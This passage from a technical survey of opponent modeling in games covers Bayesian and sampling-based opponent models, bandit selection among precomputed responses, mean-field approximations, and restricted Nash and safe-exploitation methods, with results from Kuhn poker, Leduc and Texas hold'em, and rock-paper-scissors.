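The posterior becomes a mixture of two sets of counts, one with an extra big bet for the Jack and the other with one for the King. More hidden hands create more possibilities. After 101 big bets and 100 small ones, there are 102 × 101 = 10,302 ways to divide the bets between the two cards. Ganzfried and Sun derived an exact formula that sums over all of them, and a computer evaluated it in 19 milliseconds. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of possible cards and actions, so the formula is impractical for most games.

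An agent that never sees its opponents' cards may learn nothing from their play, even with an exact calculation. Ganzfried and Sun tested their exact calculation under this condition, against opponents drawn at random from a prior with a count of 2 for each action. The agent averaged about $0 per hand both at the start and after 100 hands. A best response to each opponent's true strategy would have averaged $0.50, and the equilibrium strategy lost $0.375. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that an agent must see some of its opponents' cards to improve on its prior. However, the result depends on their choice of prior, which treated the King and the Jack identically. No sequence of bets could make the agent believe that an opponent bet big more often with one card than with the other, so it always called.

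Poker players see some of their opponents' cards at showdowns, but counting only those cards is misleading. Southey and colleagues describe how this affected Vexbot, an earlier program that learned from observed frequencies. Vexbot could wrongly estimate that its opponent would always show a winning hand in certain situations. It would then fold in those situations, and because a player who folds doesn't see the opponent's cards, it never got the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

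A Bayesian agent can use every hand to infer its opponent's strategy. After a showdown, it calculates how likely each possible strategy was to take the observed actions with the card shown. After a fold, it averages this probability over the cards the opponent might have held, weighted by how likely each card was. Suppose the agent bets with the King in two-player Kuhn poker and the opponent folds. The opponent was equally likely to hold the Queen or the Jack. A strategy that always folds the Jack and folds the Queen 20% of the time would fold here with probability 60%. A strategy that folds each card 60% of the time would fold with the same probability, so the fold does not help the agent distinguish between them. A call with the Queen would help, because the first strategy makes that call 80% of the time and the second only 40%.

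### Three responses to uncertain beliefs

Southey and colleagues made the calculation manageable by sampling. Before each match, their agent drew 1,000 complete strategies from the prior. After each hand, it multiplied every sample's weight by the probability of what it had just seen. They tried three ways to act on the weights:

- *Bayesian best response* plays a best response to the whole weighted set.
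- *Max a posteriori response* plays a best response to the sample with the highest weight.
- *Thompson's response* picks one sample at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and plays a best response to it.

The Bayesian best response, the max a posteriori response and Thompson's response can lead to different actions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the agent gives weight 0.4 to "always rock", 0.3 to "always scissors" and 0.3 to an even mixture of paper and scissors. The weighted average is 0.4 rock, 0.15 paper and 0.45 scissors, so the Bayesian best response is rock, which earns 0.3 on average. The max a posteriori response is paper, because "always rock" is the most likely single strategy, but paper loses 0.05 on average. Thompson's response plays paper 40% of the time and the other two actions 30% each, for an average of about 0. But it keeps trying different actions, which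 may reveal more about the opponent.

In 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em against opponents drawn from the prior, all three responses won more than both an equilibrium strategy and Vexbot, and differed little from one another. In matches against an equilibrium player, one of the agent's 1,000 sampled strategies dominated the weights within 20 hands, so all three methods were responding to nearly the same strategy. Twenty hands are far too few to learn how someone plays Leduc, so the agent had only found which of its samples fitted best.

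Independent counts are useless in Texas hold'em because a player almost never sees the same information set twice. Southey and colleagues instead used a prior with ten parameters chosen by an expert, including how often a player bluffs compared with an equilibrium strategy. One observed bluff then changes the agent's predictions in many other situations. Over 200 hands, Thompson's response with this prior did about as well as Vexbot.

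Using too few sampled strategies can make the agent play worse as it gathers data. In Ganzfried and Sun's betting game, Bayesian best response with ten samples lost $0.07 a hand before it had seen anything and $0.31 after 100 hands, nearly as much as the equilibrium strategy. Because the agent never saw a card, it gave the weight to the sampled strategy that best matched how often the opponent bet big, even if that strategy made its big bets with the wrong cards. With 1,000 samples, the loss after 25 hands was less than one cent.

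### Measuring deviations from an equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, start from the assumption that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, and change it only as far as the evidence requires. Their method, *deviation-based best response*, does not use the opponent's cards at all. At each point in the betting, it counts the opponent's actions and adds five imaginary hands of equilibrium play. The estimated probability of an action is

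(5*p* + *c*) / (5 + *n*),

where *p* is its probability at equilibrium, *c* is how often the opponent has taken it, and *n* is how often the opponent has had the choice. For example, if an equilibrium player would raise 50% of the time and the opponent has raised in 5 hands out of 20, the estimate is 7.5/25 = 30%.

Knowing that an opponent raises 30% of the time does not reveal which hands they raise with, so the method assumes these are the best 30%. It starts with the hands that an equilibrium player would raise and removes the weakest until 30% of all hands remain. This models an opponent who is too cautious but otherwise sensible.

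Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their agent followed an approximate equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then built a new model every 50 hands. The table compares its scores, in small bets per hand, with those of a program that kept to the equilibrium strategy throughout.

| Opponent | Equilibrium | Deviation-based best response |
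|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Always raise | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Always fold | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GUS2 (2008 competition) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak (2008 competition) | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot (2009 competition) | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The adaptive agent won more from every opponent, but Ganzfried and Sandholm had picked the competition programs because they were the weakest entrants. They acknowledge that a strong opponent might be able to exploit their agent, and suggest returning to equilibrium play when the agent's win rate is low.

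The matches also exposed a problem with learning while playing an equilibrium strategy. Against GUS2 and the player who always raised, the win rate fell for several hundred hands after the agent began to exploit them. The equilibrium strategy rarely takes some actions, so the agent had seen few of the opponent's responses to them and still assumed the opponent would respond as an equilibrium player would. In hand 1,006 against the constant raiser, the agent kept raising on the last betting round with a very weak hand. An equilibrium player would have folded many hands to those raises, but this opponent raised again.

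### Choosing among prepared responses

In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) used hand records from 13 programs in the 2010 computer poker competition to compute a response to each program in advance. They limited how much an optimal opponent could win against any of these responses. During a match, the agent only had to find out which response worked best, without estimating the opponent's strategy.

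It did this with a *bandit algorithm*, so called because the problem resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm, a version of Exp4, gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total winnings. The agent mixes the responses according to these weights. No weight falls below 2%, so the agent never drops a response completely.

The agent can learn about every response from each hand, including responses it mostly did not follow. It can estimate what each response would have won with any private cards the agent might have held, because an opponent's actions cannot depend on cards the opponent has not seen. Averaging over those possible cards removes much of the luck of the deal. An agent with four responses needs to estimate only four numbers, although the full game has over 10¹⁴ information sets.

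Bard and colleagues chose the four responses one at a time, each time adding the one that would most increase the agent's winnings if the agent always knew which response to use. The table shows average winnings against imitations of all 13 programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Agent | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 174 |
| One fixed response | 275 |
| Larger set of responses | 290 |
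| Four responses | 293 |

The fixed response does not adapt during the match. Bard and colleagues computed it from the combined records of the programs behind the four responses. It achieved about 85% of the improvement over equilibrium play, so most of the benefit came from having data on similar opponents and only a little from adapting to the current opponent.

They then tested the agent against the programs from the 2011 competition. With four responses, it would have won with 317 thousandths to the runner-up's 277. With the larger set, it would have led by only 290 to 275, which was within the margin of error. More responses take longer to compare, which can cancel the benefit of having a better one available. Four of the 2011 programs had the same names as programs in the 2010 data, so the field was not entirely new to the agent.

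### An agent for three-player poker

None of these experiments had more than one opponent at a time. Ganzfried and colleagues extended Bayesian best response to several opponents, combining Southey and colleagues' sampling with an equilibrium as the prior. For three-player Kuhn poker, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose an equilibrium strategy for the agent to play at first, and another as the centre of the prior for the opponents. Move any probability in the prior below 0.05 or above 0.95 to that limit, so that the agent considers no action impossible.
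2. Draw ten strategies for each opponent in each seat. At each information set, the draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution whose counts are four times the equilibrium probabilities.
3. For each seating, pair every sample for one opponent with every sample for the other. This gives 100 pairs, all with the same weight at first.
4. After each hand, multiply the weight of each pair by the probability that the agent would have seen what it saw if the opponents were using those two strategies. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
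5. After 100 hands, start playing a best response to the weighted average of each opponent's samples, and update the averages after every hand.

Suppose there were only two samples for an opponent, one that calls a bet with the Queen 10% of the time and one that calls it 40% of the time. If the opponent calls and shows a Queen, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8. The agent now expects a call with the Queen 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 34% of the time, up from 25%.

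The agent weights pairs because the opponents' hidden cards come from the same deck. If one opponent has the King, the other does not, so how the agent explains one opponent's fold affects how it explains the other's.

This agent played against the ten student programs from the earlier tournament and three exact equilibrium strategies. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand, with standard errors of about 0.5. The second column gives results from a repeat of the experiment in which the agent used an uninformed prior, with a count of 2 for every action.

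| Player | Equilibrium prior | Uninformed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 48 | −54 |
| Equilibrium 1 | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Equilibrium 3 | 35 | 44 |
| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | −172 | −175 |

The agent finished first when it used the equilibrium prior, about 33 chips per 3,000-hand match ahead of the best equilibrium strategy. When it used the uninformed prior, it finished second to last and lost about 162 chips per match.

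Both priors used a total count of four at each information set, so the strength of the prior does not explain the difference. Strategies drawn from an uninformed prior fold an Ace to a bet, and call with a Jack, about half the time. With 16 decisions in each seat, none of ten such samples, nor any average of them, is likely to resemble a competent player. The agent was probably trying to exploit mistakes that most of its opponents did not make. Samples centred on an equilibrium rarely contain such mistakes, so the agent starts with a reasonable model and only has to learn smaller differences.

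An equilibrium can thus be a useful description of competent play even where playing it guarantees nothing. But the prior fitted this field unusually well, since it was centred on Equilibrium 3, one of the opponents, and the other two equilibrium strategies belonged to the same family. The same prior can mislead an agent against players who are far from equilibrium, as the constant raiser showed. A prior's usefulness depends on whether it resembles the field, and an uninformed prior also worked well for Southey and colleagues, whose opponents were drawn from it.

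Other settings mattered less. The agent got similar results whether it started exploiting at the first hand, the 200th, or any point between, so the initial period of observation was unnecessary in this game. Its winnings improved steadily as it used more samples.

### Models that never reach the true strategy

Ganzfried calls an opponent-modeling method *consistent* if its model approaches the true strategy of any static opponent as the number of rounds grows, whatever samples the method uses. He proved in 2025 that Bayesian best response with a fixed set of samples is not consistent.

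His first example is the opponent from earlier who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Say the agent has three samples:

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

The agent's model is always a weighted average of these samples, so the probability it assigns to rock can never exceed 0.5. This does not hurt the agent here, because the weights converge on the first sample, and paper is the best response to both that sample and the true strategy.

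The second example shows that the model can fail even when an average of the samples would be exactly right. The opponent plays each action one third of the time, and the samples are

(0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

Giving each sample a weight of one third would reproduce the opponent's strategy. But an agent using Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one sample is the true strategy and shifts weight toward the most likely one. Three rounds in which the opponent plays each action once have probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 under the first sample, 0.018 under the second and 0.030 under the third. The first sample's small advantage compounds every three rounds, and after 300 rounds it has about 99.8% of the weight. The agent then always plays scissors, expecting to win 0.2 a round, but it averages 0. An opponent who noticed could beat it every time.

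With enough samples, one of them will be close to the true strategy, but the number required may grow exponentially with the size of the game. Ganzfried's replacement searches all possible strategies for the one with the highest posterior density. It uses the weights on sequences of actions from the sequence form. If *y*ᵣ is the opponent's weight on sequence *r*, the method maximises

Σᵣ (αᵣ − 1) log *y*ᵣ + Σₜ log Σᵣ *q*ᵣ *y*ᵣ.

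The first part is the prior. The second part has one term for each hand *t*, with an inner sum over the sequences that fit what the agent saw, weighted by the card probabilities *q*ᵣ. For example, if the agent bets with the King and the opponent folds, the term is the logarithm of the average of the weights on folding the Queen and folding the Jack.

Each inner sum is linear in the unknown weights, so the whole expression is concave if every αᵣ is at least 1. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so repeatedly moving uphill can find the maximum. This approach handles hidden cards without listing the ways they might have been dealt.

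The solution is the posterior's highest point, or mode. In the example with six rocks, two papers and two scissors, the mode is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while the mean is 7/13, 3/13 and 3/13. A best response to the mode is not always the best choice after a limited number of hands, but the mode is much easier to compute.

Consistency also depends on how the agent plays. Its observations must be enough to identify the opponent's strategy, and it must keep taking the actions that produce them in a steady share of hands. An agent that always bets never finds out what its opponent does after a check. Ganzfried notes that playing a best response to the current model does not ensure enough exploration.

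He tested the method in two-player Kuhn poker against 100 opponents drawn from a prior with a count of 2 for each action. The sampling methods used ten samples each. These are the average winnings in the last of 3,000 hands, in chips:

| Method | Winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
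| Max a posteriori response | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

Ganzfried's method overtook the others within the first hundred hands and came very close to the maximum. But Bayesian best response, which is not consistent, still earned 97% of the maximum. All four modelling methods beat the best equilibrium strategy from the first hand, when they had learned almost nothing about the opponent. Most of this advantage came from a prior that described the opponents exactly, which a designer would not normally have.

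### Averaging opponents separately

With several opponents, an agent can estimate each one's strategy correctly and still misjudge its own payoff. In the earlier coin game, player 1 may bet that players 2 and 3 show different sides, winning 2 points if they differ and losing 1 if they match. Suppose players 2 and 3 each always show heads or always show tails, and player 1 considers all four combinations equally likely. Player 1 bets, loses, and learns only that the others matched.

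The remaining possibilities are that both opponents show heads or both show tails, each with probability ½. If player 1 averages each opponent separately, both appear to show heads half the time. Player 1 then expects them to differ in half the rounds, so another bet seems worth ½ a point. But they will match again, and player 1 will lose 1 point. The opponents seem connected, though they have not coordinated, because player 1's evidence was about both of them together, as it often is after a poker hand with folded cards.

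Ganzfried therefore warns that a model of several opponents must preserve the joint distribution over their strategies. The earlier algorithm for three-player Kuhn poker keeps weights on pairs of strategies, but loses the joint distribution when it averages each opponent's strategies separately before choosing a response. The agent's success suggests that the error was tolerable in that game, although the experiment did not measure the error. The agent could avoid it by calculating payoffs against each pair of strategies and averaging the payoffs instead of the strategies.

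The same mistake can occur with a single opponent who acts more than once in a hand. Say an opponent is equally likely to be someone who always checks and then calls, or someone who always bets and would fold after a check. Averaging each decision separately gives a probability of ½ for checking and ½ for calling after a check. Multiplying them gives "check, then call" a probability of ¼, but its true probability is ½. Averaging the weights on whole sequences gives the right answer.

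### Many opponents

Keeping the joint distribution takes a lot of computation, because with *k* samples for each opponent and *n* players, the agent has to update *k*^(*n* − 1) combinations after every hand.

| Number of opponents | Combinations with 10 samples each | Combinations with 1,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 9 | 1 billion | 10²⁷ |

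Ganzfried's optimization method also has this difficulty. With two or more opponents, the probability of a hand contains products of the opponents' unknown weights, so the problem is no longer concave and a search may stop at a local maximum below the global one.

An agent needs much less data if it assumes that opponents belong to a few shared *types*. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that predict an opponent's type and then use a strategy that works well against that type. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player either plays uniformly at random or plays rock 80% of the time, and both types are equally likely at first. Three rocks in a row are (0.8 ÷ ⅓)³ ≈ 13.8 times as likely from the second type, so after seeing them the agent is 93% sure it faces that type. As with a fixed set of samples, if the player is neither type, the agent may become just as confident in the wrong answer.

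Types also reduce the number of combinations when it doesn't matter which opponent is which. Three types can be assigned to twenty opponents in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. But if payoffs depend only on how many opponents are of each type, the agent has only 231 cases to consider.

The types can come from experts, records of past play, or training. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* uses a population of trained agents to generate an opponent model before play begins. *E-HBA* (2019) adds beliefs about types to algorithms that, like Bard and colleagues' agent, choose among prepared strategies. It found that this could significantly improve the algorithms in simple repeated games.

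An agent with hundreds of opponents can track their aggregate behaviour instead of modelling each one. *Mean-field* methods treat all the others as a single average opponent. If six of ten neighbours play rock, two play paper and two play scissors, the *mean action* is 0.6 rock, 0.2 paper and 0.2 scissors. The amount of computation then no longer grows with the number of combinations of opponents. Another version tracks the fraction of agents in each situation. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) explains that if the agents are interchangeable and share a strategy, these fractions and the strategy together determine the aggregate statistics of their actions.

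The mean action is sufficient if an agent plays the same two-player game against every opponent and adds up the results. For example, a player who makes one rock-paper-scissors move against ten opponents at once needs to know only how many of them will choose each action on average. The mean action is not sufficient in the coin game above, where the payoff depends on whether players 2 and 3 match. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) likewise finds that breaking interactions down into pairs can cause significant errors. The mean action also ignores who took each action, so it suits a large anonymous market better than a poker table, where a player's seat matters.

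An agent usually has to estimate the average as well. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that we generally cannot assume an agent observes the whole population. In one approach, the agent counts the actions it can see and uses a Dirichlet distribution to estimate the rest. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) reports that this improved on the basic mean-field method. But the paper also describes a case where the estimate leads an agent away from the move that would help its teammates surround a target, and it argues for giving more weight to the neighbours that matter most. If the population contains distinct types of agents, an agent can keep a separate average for each type, as the survey *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

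## How can an agent exploit opponents without exposing itself?

An agent can act on an opponent model and still limit how much it loses if the model is wrong. In two-player zero-sum games, several methods guarantee such a limit. With more players, it is unclear what payoff the agent should protect.

### Why best responses are brittle

A best response commits fully to exploiting any bias in the agent's model of its opponent, even a slight one. Suppose an agent believes that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 34% of the time and the other two actions 33% each. The best response is to always play paper, which gains 0.01 a round on average if the model is right and loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. The agent would take the same risk against an opponent who always played rock, but could gain a hundred times as much.

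Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this risk in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modeled each of seven programs in a simplified version of the game, typically from 5 million observed hands, then computed a best response to each model. Every response beat its intended opponent, but most lost to the other programs. One program, A60, was so weak that the best response to it won 2.17 small bets per hand, nearly three times what a player who always folds would lose. Yet the responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

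A best response can lose part of its gain even when the model closely matches the opponent. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 from it, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239.

### Spending a risk budget well

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposes limiting the possible loss before choosing a response. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε, meaning that its average payoff against any opponent is at most ε below the value of the game. The agent sets ε as its *risk budget*, then plays the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent.

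Against the opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the obvious way to stay within a budget of 0.1 is to play paper in 10% of rounds and choose uniformly at random in the rest. The agent then plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and gains 0.07 a round on average.

It can do twice as well. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, it earns 0.7(*p* − *s*) against this opponent. To stay within the budget, it needs

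*p* − *s* ≥ −0.1, *s* − *r* ≥ −0.1, *r* − *p* ≥ −0.1,

which are its payoffs against pure rock, paper and scissors. The last two conditions allow *p* to exceed *r* by 0.1 and *r* to exceed *s* by 0.1, so *p* can exceed *s* by 0.2. The best strategy is therefore about 0.333, 0.433 and 0.233, which gains 0.14 a round.

The simple mixture loses 0.1 if the opponent plays scissors but nothing if the opponent plays paper, so it could accept a loss against paper too. The better strategy loses 0.1 in either case. Its worst-case loss is still 0.1, because the opponent cannot play both at once. All the extra probability it gives to paper comes from scissors, the agent's worst action against this opponent.

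| Risk budget | Gain from simple mixing | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1/3 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In some games, an agent can get two thirds of the gain from exploiting an opponent by taking only the first third of the risk. Matching pennies doesn't allow this. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. With only two actions, there is only one way to lean towards heads, so the agent can do no better than simply mixing safe and exploitative play. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that in this game, any strategy that captures more of the opportunity when its belief is right must risk more when the belief is wrong.

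### Restricted Nash responses

Searching directly for the best ε-safe strategy was too slow for anything much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues found the same strategies by computing an equilibrium, which existing algorithms could do in large games. They change the game so that, with probability *c*, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise, the opponent is free to try to beat the agent. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *c* is 0 and a best response to the model when *c* is 1.

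Against the 0.8/0.1/0.1 opponent, the response changes in jumps:

- When *c* is below 5/12, the model accounts for less than a third of all rounds being rock. The free part of the opponent's play can add enough paper and scissors to make the overall mixture uniform, so the agent also plays uniformly.
- Between 5/12 and 20/27 (about 0.74), there is too much rock to hide. The agent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which is the best strategy for a budget of 1/3.
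- Above 20/27, the agent always plays paper.

At exactly 5/12, the agent can choose any mixture of uniform play and the rock-and-paper strategy, including the 0.333, 0.433 and 0.233 mixture found above. Poker has many more decisions, so changing *c* gives a much finer range of strategies.

Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response always earns the most against the model among strategies that are no more exploitable. Let its exploitability be ε. The free part of the opponent's play holds it to *v* − ε, where *v* is the value of the game, so its payoff in the modified game is

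*c* × (payoff against the model) + (1 − *c*)(*v* − ε).

Any other ε-safe strategy earns at least *v* − ε from the free part. If it earned more against the model, it would earn more in total, and the restricted Nash response would not be a best response in the modified game.

The researchers then computed a restricted response to each of the seven programs, choosing *c* so that each response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. This table compares four of these responses with the best responses to the same programs, in the same units. "Others" is the average against the other six programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy.

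| Intended opponent | Best response: intended | Best response: others | Restricted: intended | Restricted: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |

The equilibrium strategy won 93 from A60 and 41 from A80, so the restricted responses earned six to seven times as much from these weak programs. But the equilibrium strategy averaged between 51 and 59 against the "others" in each row, more than any restricted response did. A risk budget limits the loss from misidentifying the opponent but does not eliminate it. The restricted response to S1239 could earn slightly more than the best response because the researchers computed both from a model in the simplified game, then played them in the full game.

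Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that used a bandit algorithm to choose among four responses during a match. They tested it against two competition programs that had not been used in its design. It won more than the equilibrium strategy when choosing among restricted responses, but did poorly when choosing among best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

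A restricted Nash response uses a single number to represent the agent's confidence in its whole model of the opponent. But an agent usually knows far more about some parts of its opponent's play than others. In poker, for example, it may have seen thousands of opening bets but only two responses to a late raise.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this could make restricted responses counterproductive. Their opponent was a slightly too aggressive hold'em program against which no strategy in the simplified game could win more than 0.028 bets per hand. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *c* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of the program playing itself were no use either, because in those hands it never entered many of the situations that the response would lead it into. For situations missing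 from the data, the model predicted that the opponent would always call, which was often wrong.

Their solution, the *data-biased response*, sets the confidence separately at each information set. One version uses

*c*(*I*) = *c*ₘₐₓ × *n* / (*n* + *s*),

where *n* is how often the agent has seen the opponent act at information set *I*, *c*ₘₐₓ is the highest confidence allowed, and *s* controls how quickly confidence grows. With *s* = 1, the confidence is half the maximum after one observation and nine tenths after nine. Where there are no observations, the opponent in the modified game plays freely, so the agent prepares for the worst.

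With this rule, the agent also does not have to choose a single prior, a choice that mattered so much in three-player Kuhn poker. Johanson and Bowling proved that the resulting strategy maximises the worst-case expected payoff over all independent Dirichlet priors whose counts add up to at most *s* at each information set.

In the experiments, data-biased responses made a small profit even with 100 or 1,000 observed hands, and became only marginally more exploitable unless *c*ₘₐₓ was 1. They also worked with data from self-play, though less well than with data from a player who never folds. A cruder version, which relied on the model as soon as it had a single observation, still did worse against the real opponent as *c*ₘₐₓ increased.

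### Risking only what the opponent has given away

With a fixed budget of 0.1 a round, an agent could still lose 100 points over 1,000 rounds to an opponent who understood its strategy. McCracken and Bowling therefore let the budget change with the results. After each round *t*, their algorithm sets

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + *f*(*t* + 1) + *u*(σₜ, *a*ₜ) − *v*,

where *u*(σₜ, *a*ₜ) is what the agent's mixed strategy earns on average against the action the opponent took. Using this average keeps the agent from treating lucky draws from its own strategy as evidence of success. The allowance *f* shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1/*t*, so the agent's expected total can fall below 0 by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T* after *T* rounds. That is about 7.5 points in 1,000 rounds, against any opponent.

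They added this rule to each of 24 programs from the first rock-paper-scissors competition. Whenever a program recommended an action, the modified version gave that action as much probability as the budget allowed. The scores of 15 programs rose significantly, and none fell significantly. All 24 modified programs scored above 0, including five whose original versions had scored below 0. The weaker programs gained the most because they had more often failed to predict their opponents.

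Without the allowance, the agent can risk only what its opponent's mistakes have already given it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) developed algorithms on this principle. This result disproved a conjecture from their earlier work on deviation-based best response, that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game.

An agent can exploit an opponent safely when the opponent plays a *gift*, which *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes as a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than the value of the game without taking any risk. It can later risk the accumulated surplus to exploit the opponent.

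In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's only equilibrium strategy is uniform play, and every opponent action does equally well against it. Even an opponent who always plays rock therefore gives the agent no gifts, so the balance stays at 0 and the agent can never safely favor paper.

Now suppose the opponent can also pass, which gives the agent 1 point whatever the agent does. Uniform play is still the agent's only equilibrium strategy, but a pass is a gift that raises its balance to 1. The agent can then safely play pure paper for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance returns to 0 and the agent is no worse off than if it had played the equilibrium against a competent opponent. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2.

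A single gift can therefore be enough to sustain exploitation. Against the 0.8/0.1/0.1 opponent, the balance is eight times as likely to rise as to fall in each round. A starting balance of 1 has only a one in eight chance of ever running out, so the agent will probably go on exploiting this opponent indefinitely. An opponent who passes deliberately, as bait, has already lost at least as much as it can win back through the trap.

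The agent can use small gains from the opponent's mistakes immediately to play slightly exploitable strategies, or save them until they cover the risk of a full best response. In poker, the agent may see only part of the opponent's strategy, so it calculates its gains by assuming that the opponent played perfectly in every situation it didn't observe. In two-player Kuhn poker with a Queen, a King and an Ace, an opponent who calls a bet with the Queen is certain to lose, and the showdown reveals the mistake. Folding the Ace to a bet is also a mistake, but the agent doesn't see folded cards, so it cannot safely count the gain.

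These algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is not available in large games. Jeary and Turrini instead measure gifts from the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that starts with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 loses an average of 0.1 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. If the opponent plays anything else, the agent does better than −0.1 on average and adds the difference to its balance. This makes exploitation possible even in rock-paper-scissors, but only because the agent's guarantee is now −0.1 a round instead of the 0 it would get from uniform play.

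*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise measures safety relative to the strategy a program starts with. It argues that every practical strategy in a large game is already somewhat exploitable, so adaptation should only have to avoid making the strategy more exploitable.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

An agent can also reduce its risk by waiting for evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes that an agent first play an equilibrium strategy and switch to exploitation only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the opponent is also playing an equilibrium strategy. The test checks how often the opponent takes each action and whether successive actions are independent.

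He applied it to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer, and it rejected uniform random play for 195 of them. For 168 of these, only the order of their actions revealed the weakness, so an agent that just counted actions would probably have missed it. The other 305 may not have been playing uniformly either, since 50 rounds would usually be too few to detect someone who plays rock 40% of the time.

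A test like this determines when to exploit an opponent but not how much. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses the evidence more gradually, by keeping a set of possible strategies that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability. The agent's expected payoff then stays above the value of the game with high probability, but this guarantee fails if the set doesn't contain the true strategy.

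Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, remove this dependence on the model. Their method starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy and works as follows in two-player Leduc hold'em:

1. Group similar situations into 12 pools, according to the betting round, the strength of the hand and whether the player faces a raise. Count the opponent's actions in each pool, estimating the cards it does not show.
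2. Put a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals are wide enough that the agent can check them after every hand, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during the match.
3. Treat a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency.
4. Build a model that follows the equilibrium strategy except for confirmed deviations, and assume that each of these is as small as its interval allows.
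5. Compute restricted responses to this model, raising the confidence *c* by at most two steps at each of six checkpoints.
6. Before playing a response, compute the most that any opponent could win against it. If this exceeds the budget, discard the response and use a lower confidence.

Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time in one pool, and the interval for the opponent's raising rate runs from 35% to 55%. The deviation is confirmed because the whole interval lies above 20%. The model then adds 15 percentage points to the opponent's raising probability throughout the pool, which is the difference between 20% and the interval's lower end. The best estimate of the deviation, based on the interval's midpoint, would be 25 points.

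The last step provides the guarantee because it examines the complete strategy the agent is about to play and does not rely on the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent may win less than predicted, but its expected loss per hand stays within the budget, even against an opponent who knows the agent's strategy.

Li and Huang tested the method on 24 opponents in 800-hand matches, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the opponents played an equilibrium strategy with one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy the agent used.

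| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 | Not limited |
| Best response half the time | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *c* = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

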